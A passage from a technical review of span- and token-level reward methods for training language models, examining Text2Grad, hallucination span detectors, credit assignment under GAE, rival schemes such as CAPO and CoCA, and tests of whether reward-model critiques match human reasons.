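Still, the UltraFeedback results give the claim some support. Per 100 poor tokens in GPT-4o's annotations, reasoning reduced the mistaken marks from about 53 to 26, but also reduced the correct ones from 35 to 22. That looks like an improvement unless losing a correct mark does at least twice as much harm as adding a mistaken one. The policy trained with the more precise reward model also did better on all three question-answering benchmarks. But reasoning changed which phrases GPT-4o selected as well as how many the reward model found, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect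 of precision. Even with reasoning, the reward model's precision was only 0.46, which is weak if precision is what matters.

### Training detectors to match human spans

Text2Grad's reward model learned to mark spans by imitation, but a detector can also learn by reinforcement, with a reward for marking the right passages. Most of this work concerns hallucinations, which here means statements that a source document contradicts or doesn't support. The usual test is RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the hallucinated spans in model-written summaries, answers and descriptions of data.

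Su, Hu and colleagues introduced an early example, RL4HS, in 2025. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes RL4HS's reward as the F1 between the spans marked by the detector and those marked by humans. F1 is undefined when neither marks any spans. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of reward and sets it to 1 in that case.

This reward treats clean and flawed responses unequally. The detector earns the full reward on a clean response by marking nothing, but usually earns only part of it on a flawed one, where it has to mark the right words. Suppose marking a passage earns 0.6 on average if the response is flawed and nothing if it is clean. If the detector estimates a 50% chance that the response is flawed, marking a passage has an expected reward of 0.3, while marking nothing has one of 0.5. Marking a passage has the higher expected reward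 only when the estimated chance of an error is above 62.5%.

RL4HS corrects for the imbalance with class-aware policy optimization (CAPO). Dong and colleagues compared CAPO with the standard method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same input and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They started both methods from the same 4-billion-parameter model and counted matches in characters.

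| Detector on RAGTruth | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.307 | 0.711 | 0.429 |
| 4B model, supervised training only | 0.575 | 0.599 | 0.587 |
| 4B model, GRPO with the F1 reward | 0.664 | 0.551 | 0.602 |
| 4B model, CAPO | 0.622 | 0.587 | 0.604 |
| 4B model, SOPO | 0.673 | 0.598 | 0.633 |

Compared with supervised training, GRPO raised the detector's precision but lowered its recall. CAPO recovered about three quarters of the lost recall but lost nearly half of the precision gain, so F1 hardly changed.

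GPT-5 has high recall and low precision, so it marks far more text than the human annotators did. It may score lower partly because it hasn't learned how these annotators mark spans, which a model can learn by training on RAGTruth. The 4B model scored 0.436 before any training on RAGTruth.

SOPO (Socratic guided policy optimization) starts from an objection to the reward itself. Dong and colleagues argue that one number has to cover three different judgements:

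- whether the boundaries are right
- whether the detector found the whole error
- whether the marked text is in fact false

A low F1 score doesn't show whether the detector missed errors or got their boundaries wrong. The paper adds that on a span of a few words, a deviation of one token can cut F1 from 1.0 to 0.2. A drop that large is possible only when the span is extremely short. If the reference is the single character "3" and the detector marks "3 March", F1 is 0.25, but marking "in May" for "reopens in May" gives 0.60. That score is still ambiguous, because a detector would also get 0.60 by finding three of seven equally long errors with perfect boundaries.

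One way to improve the detector is to add written feedback during training. When the detector scores below a threshold such as 0.6, a teacher model with 80 billion parameters sometimes analyzes the detector's reasoning and generates a guiding question that doesn't reveal the answer. The detector then tries again, and receives a smaller reward if it needs more attempts. After training, it runs without the teacher and makes only one attempt.

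This raised F1 by about three points over GRPO and CAPO. The advantage held when the researchers ran each finished detector ten times on the test set, but they trained each detector only once, so luck in training could account for some of it. The result also doesn't confirm the objection to a single number, because SOPO still trains on F1. The gain might come from extra help with hard examples. When the teacher supplied only its analysis, F1 was 0.595, slightly below GRPO without a teacher. With only the question, F1 was 0.623. In this setting, criticism alone did not teach the detector to locate errors better.

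*HalluScope* (2026) separates the judgements a little further, for models that take images as well as text. Its training procedure pairs predicted spans with reference spans to maximize their total overlap. One reward then measures how fully and precisely the pairs match, combining completeness and boundary accuracy in a single score. Another reflects whether the detector named the right type of error.

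Yang and colleagues instead dropped the span reward. They train a detector on hallucinated responses from a second model, which is too small to label its own false passages reliably. The detector still marks spans, but its reward depends on whether it correctly judges that a response does or does not contain a hallucination. It therefore gets the same reward for marking the wrong phrase in a flawed response as for marking the right one.

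Detecting that a response contains a hallucination is much easier than marking where it is. The SOPO detector has an F1 of 0.848 for detection and 0.633 for marking. Supervised training alone had already brought the detection score to 0.847.

### Locating errors without a critique

A model that only has to find the bad passages may not need to write anything. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenHD, a detector that reads a finished solution and gives each token a probability of being part of an error. "Hallucination" here includes mistakes in logic and arithmetic. Four language models supplied the training labels by quoting the faulty passages, and the researchers gave more weight to the more reliable models.

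Only 64% of those quotations matched the solution word for word, and for one model the figure was 27%. Another model had to repair the rest before they could serve as labels. TokenHD avoids this problem by scoring tokens directly. Its users can also adjust the threshold for marking a token to trade recall against precision, which a written span map doesn't allow.

The largest TokenHD model, with 8 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.646 on flawed solutions to Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion, reached 0.636. QwQ-32B, a much larger model that writes out its reasoning, scored 0.551, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.714. On correct solutions, the larger TokenHD model left 98.7% of the tokens unmarked and the smaller one 94.8%, so the larger model's main advantage was fewer false alarms. GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, supplied the reference marks,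 so these scores measure agreement with two stronger models.

Min and colleagues also compared TokenHD with process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The best of these had 72 billion parameters and reached only 0.346. But they had spread each step's score evenly over its tokens. If five tokens in a 50-token step are wrong, a process reward model that correctly marks the step as wrong gets an F1 of 0.18. Much of the gap therefore comes from scoring whole steps instead of individual tokens, and is weak evidence of which model recognizes errors better.

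TokenHD was less accurate when a different policy wrote the solutions, which is more worrying for a reward model. It was trained on solutions by GPT-4o-mini, and its F1 fell from 0.646 to 0.414 on solutions by Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash. Adding Gemini's solutions to the training data raised F1 only to 0.425. Gemini's mistakes may be harder to find. But a policy's writing changes during training, so a locator that is accurate at the start may not stay accurate.

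The researchers then tested whether knowing where an error is helps a model fix it. They gave GPT-4o-mini its own incorrect solutions with various hints and allowed three attempts at a correction.

| Hint | Corrected within three attempts | Corrected on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 16.9% | 8.5% |
| Suspect paragraphs marked | 19.1% | 8.9% |
| Suspect tokens marked by TokenHD | 19.9% | 11.4% |
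| Reference error spans marked | 20.3% | 14.4% |

Min and colleagues stress that TokenHD's marks achieve 98% of what the reference marks do, but GPT-4o-mini achieves most of that with no marks at all. The reported percentages are all consistent with a set of 236 solutions. If so, TokenHD's marks led to seven more corrections than telling GPT-4o-mini only that the answer was wrong, and the reference marks led to eight more. Even with excellent marks, GPT-4o-mini failed to correct about 80% of the solutions. It may need an explanation of the error, which a critique would provide, or it may lack the ability to solve these problems. Testing marks and critiques together would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

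Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, look for errors using probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. One probe divides an answer into claims by estimating whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it. A second estimates whether each claim is false. To train the probes, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract claims from long factual answers and check them by searching the web. They found the two-probe arrangement critical for reliable detection. It also gives the claim boundaries and the factual judgements separate training signals, which a single F1 reward can't do.

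When the second probe flags a claim, the policy keeps, retracts or corrects it, and further probes score the attempt at about a ninetieth of the cost of using Gemini. With the complete system, the trained model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, produced 58% fewer hallucinations. Only 10 points of that came from the policy hallucinating less by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, and 13 from hallucinations that the corrections resolved. The 58% therefore measures the combined effect of detection and correction, not how accurately the probes place a claim's boundaries.

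### Disagreement over boundaries

No detector can match every reference perfectly when the references differ. The crowd workers in the study by Wu, Hu and colleagues seldom drew the same boundaries, and strong language models don't fully agree either. Min and colleagues averaged the marks of GPT-5 and o3 to make their reference. Each model's F1 against that average, which included its own marks, ranged from 0.79 to 0.88 across four sets of mathematics problems.

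Written rules also leave room for disagreement. The same paper's rubric requires human annotators to mark the smallest passage that contains the error, but also to include enough of the clause or equation to make the error understandable. Its rules conflict on mistakes that follow from earlier ones. If a solution contains "2 + 3 = 6, so twice the sum is 12", one rule requires annotators to mark both the error and the later error it causes. Under another, they should mark the later step only if it adds an independent mistake, and doubling 6 to get 12 is correct arithmetic.

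On a five-point scale, people rated the reference marks on code 4.40 for accuracy and 4.69 for completeness. Min and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy score to uncertainty about where a faulty piece of code begins and ends. Text2Grad's results on code show a similar effect. Of the passages its reward model quoted as causing an error, 55% matched GPT-4o's quotations exactly, but 79% overlapped with them by at least 90%.

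Dong and colleagues stop correcting their detector once its F1 passes a threshold, partly to avoid training it on noise in the human annotations. Fixed units remove the need to choose boundaries. Wang and colleagues trained a baseline to label predefined clauses or blocks of code as correct or incorrect, and its F1 was 0.78 on summaries and 0.81 on code. Their reward model, which chooses its own boundaries, had an F1 on poor tokens of 0.49 on summaries and 0.77 on code, calculated from its precision and recall. The comparison is rough because the labels differ, but it suggests that letting a model choose boundaries reduces accuracy more in prose than in code.

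### Omissions

Boundary disputes at least concern text that exists. An omission, like that of the children's reading group, has no location.

When code is missing something, a reward model can often mark the place where the missing part belongs. One of Text2Grad's examples is a program that should test two strings of brackets joined in either order. According to the critique, the program never checks the two combinations, and the reward model marks the loop that processes the first string. The missing check belongs in that loop, so the penalty is at least near the fault.

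A flaw in a summary seldom has one exact location. If a summary leaves out a reading group, for example, GPT-4o may mark an accurate phrase that seems less important, while the reward model marks a different phrase or nothing. Even when both detect the omission, the comparison counts a miss, and possibly a false alarm. This may partly explain why Text2Grad's reward model finds 71% of the poor tokens in programs but only 43% in summaries.

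Tests of hallucination detection mostly avoid the difficulty of locating omissions. RAGTruth counts only statements that the source contradicts or fails to support, so a detector could score perfectly without noticing that a summary omits the main point. Min and colleagues' prompt for code counts unhandled cases as errors, but the answer must be text already in the program.

Wu, Hu and colleagues scored completeness for the whole answer, without having to mark a span. Text2Grad has no such score, so a complaint about the reading group affects the policy's reward only if it results in a phrase being marked.

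## How marked spans change the policy

Text2Grad trains its policy with PPO, which receives the numbers from the span map in place of a single score for the response.

### From the span map to an update

Wang and colleagues repeat the same steps for each small batch of prompts:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt.
2. The reward model writes a critique and a span map for each response.
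3. A program gives every token a pseudo-reward: +1 inside a good span, −1 inside a poor span and 0 elsewhere.
4. The program adds the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, called the KL penalty after Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
5. The program computes an advantage for each token.
6. PPO makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.

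Every token in a span gets the full mark, so the policy can increase its total reward by lengthening praised passages.

A token's advantage depends on later rewards as well as its own, because an early word can lead the policy into a later mistake. Text2Grad uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which compares the rewards with what the policy could have expected. PPO's second network, the value network, estimates the reward still to come. Let $V_t$ be its estimate just before token $t$, and let $r_t$ be the token's pseudo-reward plus its KL penalty. Then

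$$e_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

is the amount by which token $t$ turned out better or worse than the estimate, and the advantage is

$$A_t = e_t + (\gamma\lambda)\, e_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2 e_{t+2} + \dots$$

GAE uses two constants, each at most 1. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how much GAE relies on the rewards that actually followed rather than the value network's estimates.

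PPO's limit on each update applies to each token separately. Suppose the policy gave "May" a probability of 0.30 and the limit is 20%. Once training has lowered the probability to 0.24, lowering it further no longer improves the objective. Text2Grad makes four passes over each batch with this kind of limit. The KL penalty restrains drift over the whole run, and its strength adjusts automatically to keep the drift near a target. Wang and colleagues set the strictest target for code, where a small change can break a program.

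### What "natural language gradient" means

The paper's name for its learning signal is the natural language gradient, or NL-Gradient:

$$\sum_{t} \delta_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$\delta_t$ is the pseudo-reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $y_t$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make that token more likely. The formula is an ordinary policy gradient with the marks as weights. Wang and colleagues say that the name doesn't refer to literal differentiation through text. The critique and the map are already finished text when the policy is updated, and no gradient passes back through the reward model. The formula is a simplification, since PPO weights each token by its advantage $A_t$, not by $\delta_t$.

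The policy never receives the correction that a critique may contain. Suppose that after "reopens in" the policy gives "May" a probability of 0.6, "April" 0.3 and "June" 0.1, and the reward model marks "May" as poor. A gradient step lowers the logit for "May" and raises the logits for the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. One fairly large step, taken on these three logits alone, changes the probabilities to about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. "April" gains most, but only because it was already more probable than "June". If their probabilities had been swapped, the same step would mostly have promoted "June", even if the critique gave the date as 14 April. The policy learns the right month only if it happens to write "April" in some other response and the reward model marks that as good.

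### A worked example

As an example, suppose a reward model marks "in May" as poor and "repairs" as good in the five-word summary "Reopens in May after repairs". To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each word as one token, set the value estimates and the KL penalty to zero, and use $\gamma\lambda = 0.9$. Each word's advantage is then its own pseudo-reward plus 0.9 times the next word's advantage, so we calculate the advantages from the last word to the first. The advantage of "May" is −1 + 0.9 × 0.90 = −0.19.

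| Word | Pseudo-reward | Advantage | Advantage with the total of −1 at the end | Advantage with "May" unmarked | Advantage with "May" marked good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reopens | 0 | −1.05 | −0.66 | −0.24 | 0.57 |
| in | −1 | −1.17 | −0.73 | −0.27 | 0.63 |
| May | −1 | −0.19 | −0.81 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| after | 0 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 × 0.9 = 0.90 |
| repairs | +1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

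Giving the total reward at the end penalizes every word, and "repairs", the one good word, most of all. Placing rewards at the marked spans instead gives "after" and "repairs" positive advantages, but the later positive reward nearly cancels the penalty on "May", the wrong word. GAE also carries the penalty backwards, so "reopens", which is correct and unmarked, is penalized more than five times as much as "May". *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) objects that GRPO penalizes correct reasoning before a mistake along with everything after it, because it gives all the tokens of a response the same advantage. Span rewards protect text after a mistake from this penalty better than they protect text before it.

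The last column shows the effect of a wrong sign. Marking "May" as good makes the advantage of "in" positive too, even though "in" is still marked −1, and the policy becomes more likely to repeat the whole phrase.

A missed error can do similar damage. Wang and colleagues defended their reward model's low recall by arguing that missed tokens only make the updates less dense. But an unmarked token still gets an update, even though it has no reward of its own. In this example, leaving "May" unmarked gives it an advantage of 0.81, because the positive reward for "repairs" now counts toward it with no penalty to offset it.

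A trained value network would change these numbers. If it always predicts one point of praise before the summary ends, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, the five advantages become −1.71, −1.90, −1.00, 0 and 0. The network already predicts the praise for "repairs", so that praise no longer cancels the criticism. "Reopens" is still blamed in this one response. With accurate value estimates, this blame averages out over many responses that begin with the same word, because some of them go on to give the right month, but it adds noise to each update. How precisely Text2Grad assigns credit therefore depends on the value network as well as on the marks.

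### The "nearly 3×" argument

Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect faster learning from marks on tokens. A reward on token $k$ enters the advantage of an earlier token $t$ with weight $(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}$. The same reward at the end of the response, on token $T$, enters with weight $(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}}{(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}} = (\gamma\lambda)^{-(T-k)}$$

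For $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$ and a reward 20 tokens before the end, the ratio is $0.95^{-20}$, or about 2.8. The paper concludes that token-level feedback is "nearly 3× more effective for early credit assignment".

The arithmetic is right, but the ratio compares two discount weights and doesn't measure how effectively the policy learns. The same formula gives 7.8 for a reward 40 tokens before the end. An average UltraFeedback answer is about 276 tokens long, and for its first token the formula gives over a million, which is not a plausible gain in learning.

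The ratio also depends on discounting. If $\gamma\lambda = 1$, it equals 1 at any distance and the claimed benefit disappears. That setting is not unusual. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) observes that most training methods for language models compute advantages from complete responses and give every token the same signal. The pseudocode for Text2Grad includes a version of the advantage with $\lambda = 1$, and the paper's list of training settings omits both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, so 0.95 is an illustrative value, not a reported one.

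Marks on tokens remain useful without discounting because their main benefit, which the ratio leaves out, is that a token isn't penalized for earlier errors. At $\gamma\lambda = 1$, the advantages in the worked example are −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. Giving the same total as a single reward at the end makes the advantage −1 for all five words. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that in GRPO, with a reward only at the end and no discounting, every token in a response gets identical credit. The derivation by Wang and colleagues doesn't show this benefit of marks, because their formula for the end reward adds up only the marks from token $t$ onwards, while a reward at the end covers the entire response. Their formula would give "repairs" an advantage of +1 under both schemes, but the end reward actually gives it −1.

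They also hold the value estimates constant, which removes the part of PPO that assigns credit within a response. *OPPO* (2026) explains that when the only reward comes at the end, a token's ideal advantage is the change in expected reward it causes. If the value network's estimate dropped at the mistaken words "in May", PPO would assign them the blame without any marks. In practice, the quality of such estimates is disputed. Zhang describes an alternative, VinePPO, which stops at points within a response, samples several continuations from each and averages their scores. This avoids a learned value network but requires many extra continuations. A better case for Text2Grad would be that marks supply some of the same information with less computation, which only an experiment can establish.

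### Results on three tasks

Wang and colleagues trained policies with 8 billion parameters, all from Meta's Llama 3 family, and compared Text2Grad with four other ways of training them:

- PPO with a scalar reward model.
- DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains the policy on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.
- PRM-PPO, which rewards each clause or block of code according to whether it is correct.
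- ILF (imitation learning from language feedback), which trains the policy to imitate responses improved in line with written feedback.

The table gives ROUGE-L scores for summaries and, for code, the average share of problems solved on the first attempt across four test sets. For questions, AlpacaEval measures how often a language-model judge prefers the policy's answers to a reference model's, ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

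| Method | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.195 | 61.1 | 22.6 | 80.5 | 6.87 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 61.0 | 32.6 | 81.0 | 7.01 |
| PPO | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 | 82.7 | 7.43 |
| PRM-PPO | 0.254 | 60.3 | not run | not run | not run |
| ILF | 0.259 | 62.3 | 30.1 | 80.9 | 7.08 |
| Text2Grad, annotations without reasoning | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 | 83.1 | 7.49 |
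| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 | 84.4 | 7.58 |

Text2Grad comes first in every column, but some of the gains stated in the paper's text don't match its tables. The text puts the ROUGE-L gain over PPO at 6.7 points (hundredths), but that is the gain over DPO, and the table shows a gain over PPO of 2.9. The text also puts the gain over PPO on HumanEval+, one of the four code tests, at 3.6 points, which is the average gain across all four. The gain on HumanEval+ is 0.6 points, or one problem out of 164. These look like copying errors, since the text also understates one gain, giving 3.3 ROUGE-L points over a supervised model that revises its own summaries where the table shows 6.6.

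Most of the improvement on code comes from the two versions of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, where Text2Grad scores 4.8 and 5.8 points higher than PPO. The paper's examples of individual programs show plausible repairs. In one, a function has to check that a file name contains exactly one dot. The PPO policy's program splits the name at the dot before counting the dots, so it crashes on a name with two dots, while the Text2Grad policy's program counts the dots first. Wang and colleagues inaccurately describe another repair as a single update that rewrites only the highlighted lines. An update changes parameters that affect everything the policy writes, and the policy then has to write a new program from the beginning.

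ROUGE-L is a narrow measure of a summary. GPT-4o, which wrote the annotations, scored only 0.203, well below the much smaller policies trained with PPO or Text2Grad. This is probably because its summaries differ from the references in style or length. A GPT-4 judge also favoured Text2Grad over PPO, with a win-rate gain of 12%. AlpacaEval scores should be read with similar caution, since Text2Grad's policy scored above GPT-4 on that benchmark (34.7% against 30.2%) but 12 points below it on ARC-Challenge.

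Wang and colleagues report that Text2Grad converges 22% faster than PPO on summaries. If this means 22% fewer steps, the extra time per step reduces the time saving to about 13%, before counting annotation. They also point to smoother reward curves on the other two tasks. The two methods use different rewards from different reward models, so the curves are weak evidence about policy quality.

The gains carried over to Mistral-7B, a model from another company. When trained with Text2Grad, it solved an average of 45.3% of the code problems, compared with 42.4% with PPO and 42.9% with DPO. It scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 19.6% with PPO and 26.2% with DPO. On summaries, its ROUGE-L score was only one point higher than with PPO. The result tables for both model families don't include margins of error, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

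Even the larger gains don't show that placing rewards on spans caused the improvement. PPO's reward model was trained on preference pairs, which for code came from unit tests, while Text2Grad's was trained on GPT-4o's detailed annotations. Text2Grad's policy may have improved because those annotations contained better information, not because the rewards were attached to spans. A fairer control would add up the marks from Text2Grad's own reward model and give the total as a single reward at the end of the response. Wu, Hu and colleagues made that kind of comparison in their toxicity experiment, where both versions used the same classifier, but Wang and colleagues did not. The closest comparison is PRM-PPO, since GPT-4o labelled its clauses and code blocks too. It did worse than ordinary PPO on both tasks, so neither GPT-4o's labels nor finer rewards guarantee an improvement.

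### More marks, weighted marks and unreasoned marks

On summaries, Wang and colleagues also tried labelling nearly everything, which gave about 70% of tokens a nonzero label, compared with about 30% under the span method. The annotations used six to eight times as many tokens. ROUGE-L was 0.196, practically the same as before reinforcement learning. They attribute this result to noise, because most of the extra labels fell on verbs and function words such as "the" and "of", whose quality is hard to judge in isolation. GAE may have amplified the problem. With $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$, the labels on all later tokens can together carry up to 19 times the weight of a token's own label, so many doubtful labels can outweigh a correct one.

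The result also depended heavily on how the reward was distributed within a span. Giving full reward only to nouns and verbs, and 0.2 to other words, reduced ROUGE-L from 0.291 to 0.237. Lowering the reward steadily from full strength at the start of each span to 0.1 at its last token reduced it to 0.253. Both versions still rewarded spans but did worse than PPO. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to errors in classifying words and to noisier advantages. The smaller rewards may also have left the KL penalty too strong. The declining weights average 0.55 over a span, so if the penalty stayed the same, it counted for nearly twice as much relative to the reward. The method needs careful tuning, since it leads PPO by 2.9 points and lost at least 3.8 when this weighting changed.

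The policy trained on GPT-4o's annotations without their reasoning still beat PPO on summaries, ARC-Challenge and MT-Bench, but scored 3.8 points below it on AlpacaEval. On code, it scored 3.3 points below PPO and 1.9 below the model before any reinforcement learning, so training on low-quality marks can make a policy worse.

Wang and colleagues conclude from this that structured language feedback, and not just span labels, is essential for assigning credit. But in both versions the policy learns from span labels alone, so the experiment shows that reasoning before annotation leads to more useful labels. It doesn't show whether the smaller reward model's critiques influence which spans it marks, let alone whether they give its real reasons for marking them. A more direct test would keep the labels GPT-4o produced after reasoning and train a second reward model to output only the span map.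 If a policy trained with that model did equally well, the written critique would contribute nothing to the reward.

### Rival ways to place credit

No independent group appears to have published a replication of Text2Grad by October 2026. Several groups have built other methods that assign credit to parts of a response, and most of these methods also include a judgement of the whole response in the reward.

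The closest relative is Credit Assignment Policy Optimization, by Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*. It is unrelated to the method of the same abbreviation for training hallucination detectors. A large language model critiques a mathematical solution and lists the wrong steps, and a program then sets a reward for every token:

$$R_t = 2 \times [\text{the final answer is correct}] - 1 \times [\text{token } t \text{ is in a wrong step}]$$

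Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. A sound step earns 2 in a solution with the right answer and 0 in one with the wrong answer, while a faulty step earns 1 or −1, respectively. To get the advantage, CAPO subtracts the average over all tokens in a group of solutions to the same problem, then divides by the standard deviation. CAPO doesn't add up later rewards, so a later positive reward can't cancel the penalty for an error the way it did for "May".

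Because the group's average reward is subtracted, whether training reinforces or suppresses a faulty step in a correct solution depends on how well the policy is doing. If most solutions in the group fail and the average is 0.2, the faulty step's reward of 1 is above average, so training reinforces the step. If most succeed and the average is 1.8, training suppresses it. This fits the paper's observation that step-level feedback matters most late in training, when many responses reach the right answer.

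With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, CAPO averaged 34.8% on four mathematics tests, compared with 31.2% for GRPO rewarded only for correct answers. On three tests of general reasoning, the two scored about the same (40.8% and 41.0%). The reliability of the critiques mattered more for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 21.6% on mathematics with GRPO, 20.6% with one critique per solution, and 23.7% with a majority vote over four. When Xie and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong step from 1 to 5 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its average on three mathematics tests fell from 30.2% to 26.2%, as the policy produced more long runs of easy, correct steps.

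*Know When to Stop* (2026) describes VPPO, a coarser scheme. A process reward model finds the first incorrect step in a failed solution, and training rewards the steps before it and penalizes that step and everything after it. This protects the correct beginning, unlike Text2Grad, which passes blame for an error back to earlier text. However, VPPO also penalizes any good work that follows the mistake.

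For open-ended tasks, other researchers start from a rubric, a list of requirements for the response. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a small model on passages marked by a stronger language model to estimate which tokens are relevant to each requirement. A rule or a language-model judge decides whether the response meets the requirement, and training combines an advantage for the whole response with a token-level advantage at half the weight. This raised the share of prompts on which a policy met every requirement by an average of 2.5 percentage points over the better of two response-level methods.

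Its ablation supports the view that marking spans helps only if the labels are good. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, uniform credit gave 83.0% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Random token weights gave 70.4%, well below the untrained model's 83.4%, while carefully trained weights gave 85.2%. Labels from a simpler annotation prompt gave 85.0% on IFEval but scored two points below uniform credit on a second test, where random weights did no harm. Giving the token-level part more than half the weight of the response-level part also reduced the gains.

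*CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates the amount of credit from its location more strictly. A judge checks each response in a group against each requirement. A response gets positive credit for meeting a requirement that most of the others miss, and negative credit for missing one that most of the others meet. To distribute the credit, the method shows the policy the requirement and measures how much the policy's prediction for each token changes. Tokens with larger changes get a larger share, while the average over the response stays fixed. A mistake in distributing the credit can therefore put it on the wrong words but can't change it from positive to negative.

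CoCA improved on standard rubric-based training by an average of 4.2% across medical and scientific tests, with an 8-billion-parameter policy. The same experiments also tested self-distillation, a form of detailed feedback without such an anchor, in which the policy learns to match, token by token, the predictions it makes when it can see the rubric. This lowered the average score from 55.3% to 50.4%. Rubric-based training alone reached 60.3%, and adding self-distillation reduced this to 56.7%. Zhu and colleagues explain that a policy may write better responses when it can see the rubric, but its token-by-token preferences may not favour the tokens that earn reward.

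In Text2Grad, the span map alone determines where credit goes, how much there is, and whether it is positive or negative. On code tasks, the policy's reward doesn't include unit test results, so a program that fails its tests can still earn a positive total if the reward model marks more good tokens than poor ones. CAPO's results suggest that adding the test results to the reward could help.

All of these experiments used policies with at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether larger models would gain as much. The effect of longer training is also unclear, since Text2Grad's policies were trained for only four passes over their data. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026) cautions that over long runs, the instability of fine-grained signals may outweigh their benefits over coarser, steadier ones.

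## Whether critiques give correct reasons

Text2Grad does not give the critique to its policy, but developers read it when they check or repair the reward model, and a false critique would mislead them. Researchers usually check whether a critique is correct by comparing it with a reference explanation written by people or by a stronger language model. Most of this work tests models that choose the better of two responses.

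### Matching a model's reasons with human ones

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, built a procedure called MetaJudge for this comparison. It starts from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert reviewers chose between two responses and explained their choices, and has four steps:

1. GPT-5 splits the reviewers' explanations into single reasons. It merges duplicates and drops vague remarks, such as that one response is better overall.
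2. The model under test reads the prompt and both responses, lists its five main reasons in order of importance, and then gives its verdict.
3. Another language model, the evaluator, compares the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. A reason that makes the same specific point gets 1, one that misses important parts gets 0.5, and a vague or contradictory one gets 0.
4. The scores are added up under a one-to-one rule, so that each of the model's reasons counts towards at most one human reason.

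The one-to-one rule keeps a model from earning extra credit for one broad complaint that partly matches several human reasons. If a complaint half-matches three of four human reasons, it scores 0.5 out of 4 instead of 1.5.

Let $s_{ij}$ be the score for matching human reason $i$ with the model's reason $j$, and let $\pi$ be a pairing that uses every reason at most once. The total for one comparison is that of the best pairing:

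$$S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} s_{ij}$$

Rationale consistency is the average share of human reasons recovered over $N$ comparisons, where comparison $k$ has $H_k$ human reasons:

$$RC = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

In one comparison, reviewers had three complaints about a story, including that it confusingly gives a dragon the name of an existing character, Hinata. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the right story, but on this point wrote only that the other one "has a Hinata dragon". That reason scored 0.25 and its other reasons matched none of the complaints, so its rationale consistency was 0.25/3, or 8.3%. Under the published prompt, the evaluator gives only the best match for each human reason, not a score for every pair, so it is unclear how closely the practice follows the formula.

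The main test set, HelpSteer3-Atomic, has 1,000 comparisons, divided equally between code, general conversation, multilingual tasks, and science and technology. Wang, Liu and colleagues kept only comparisons with three to seven human reasons, with an average of 4.37. They read 93 of the lists of reasons and found that they reflected what the reviewers had written. A second set, CW-Atomic, covers creative writing. Three annotators judged each of 350 pairs of texts, and the researchers kept the 207 pairs on which the annotators agreed.

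### The advertisement example

In one comparison from the paper, a user asks for advertisements for something called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and adds "count limit 100". Response A offers four slogans with hashtags. Response B offers three labelled options under a heading describing them as fewer than 100 characters. The reviewers preferred B, as did OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini.

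| Human reason | Recovered by o3 | Recovered by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Yes | No |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement | No | No |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Yes | No |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Yes | No |

o3 scores 0.75 and o3-mini scores 0 for the same verdict. o3-mini's reasons include B's emoji, its clearer separation of the options, and the heading that mentions the limit. Mentioning the limit in a heading isn't evidence that the text keeps to it, and o3-mini gave no sign of having counted.

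The human list is also open to dispute. Three of A's four slogans exceed 100 characters, though only because of their hashtags. But the user never said the limit was in characters, and the paper's discussion calls it a word count. The four slogans total about 65 words, so if the limit is in words, A complies and o3 received credit for repeating the reviewers' mistake.

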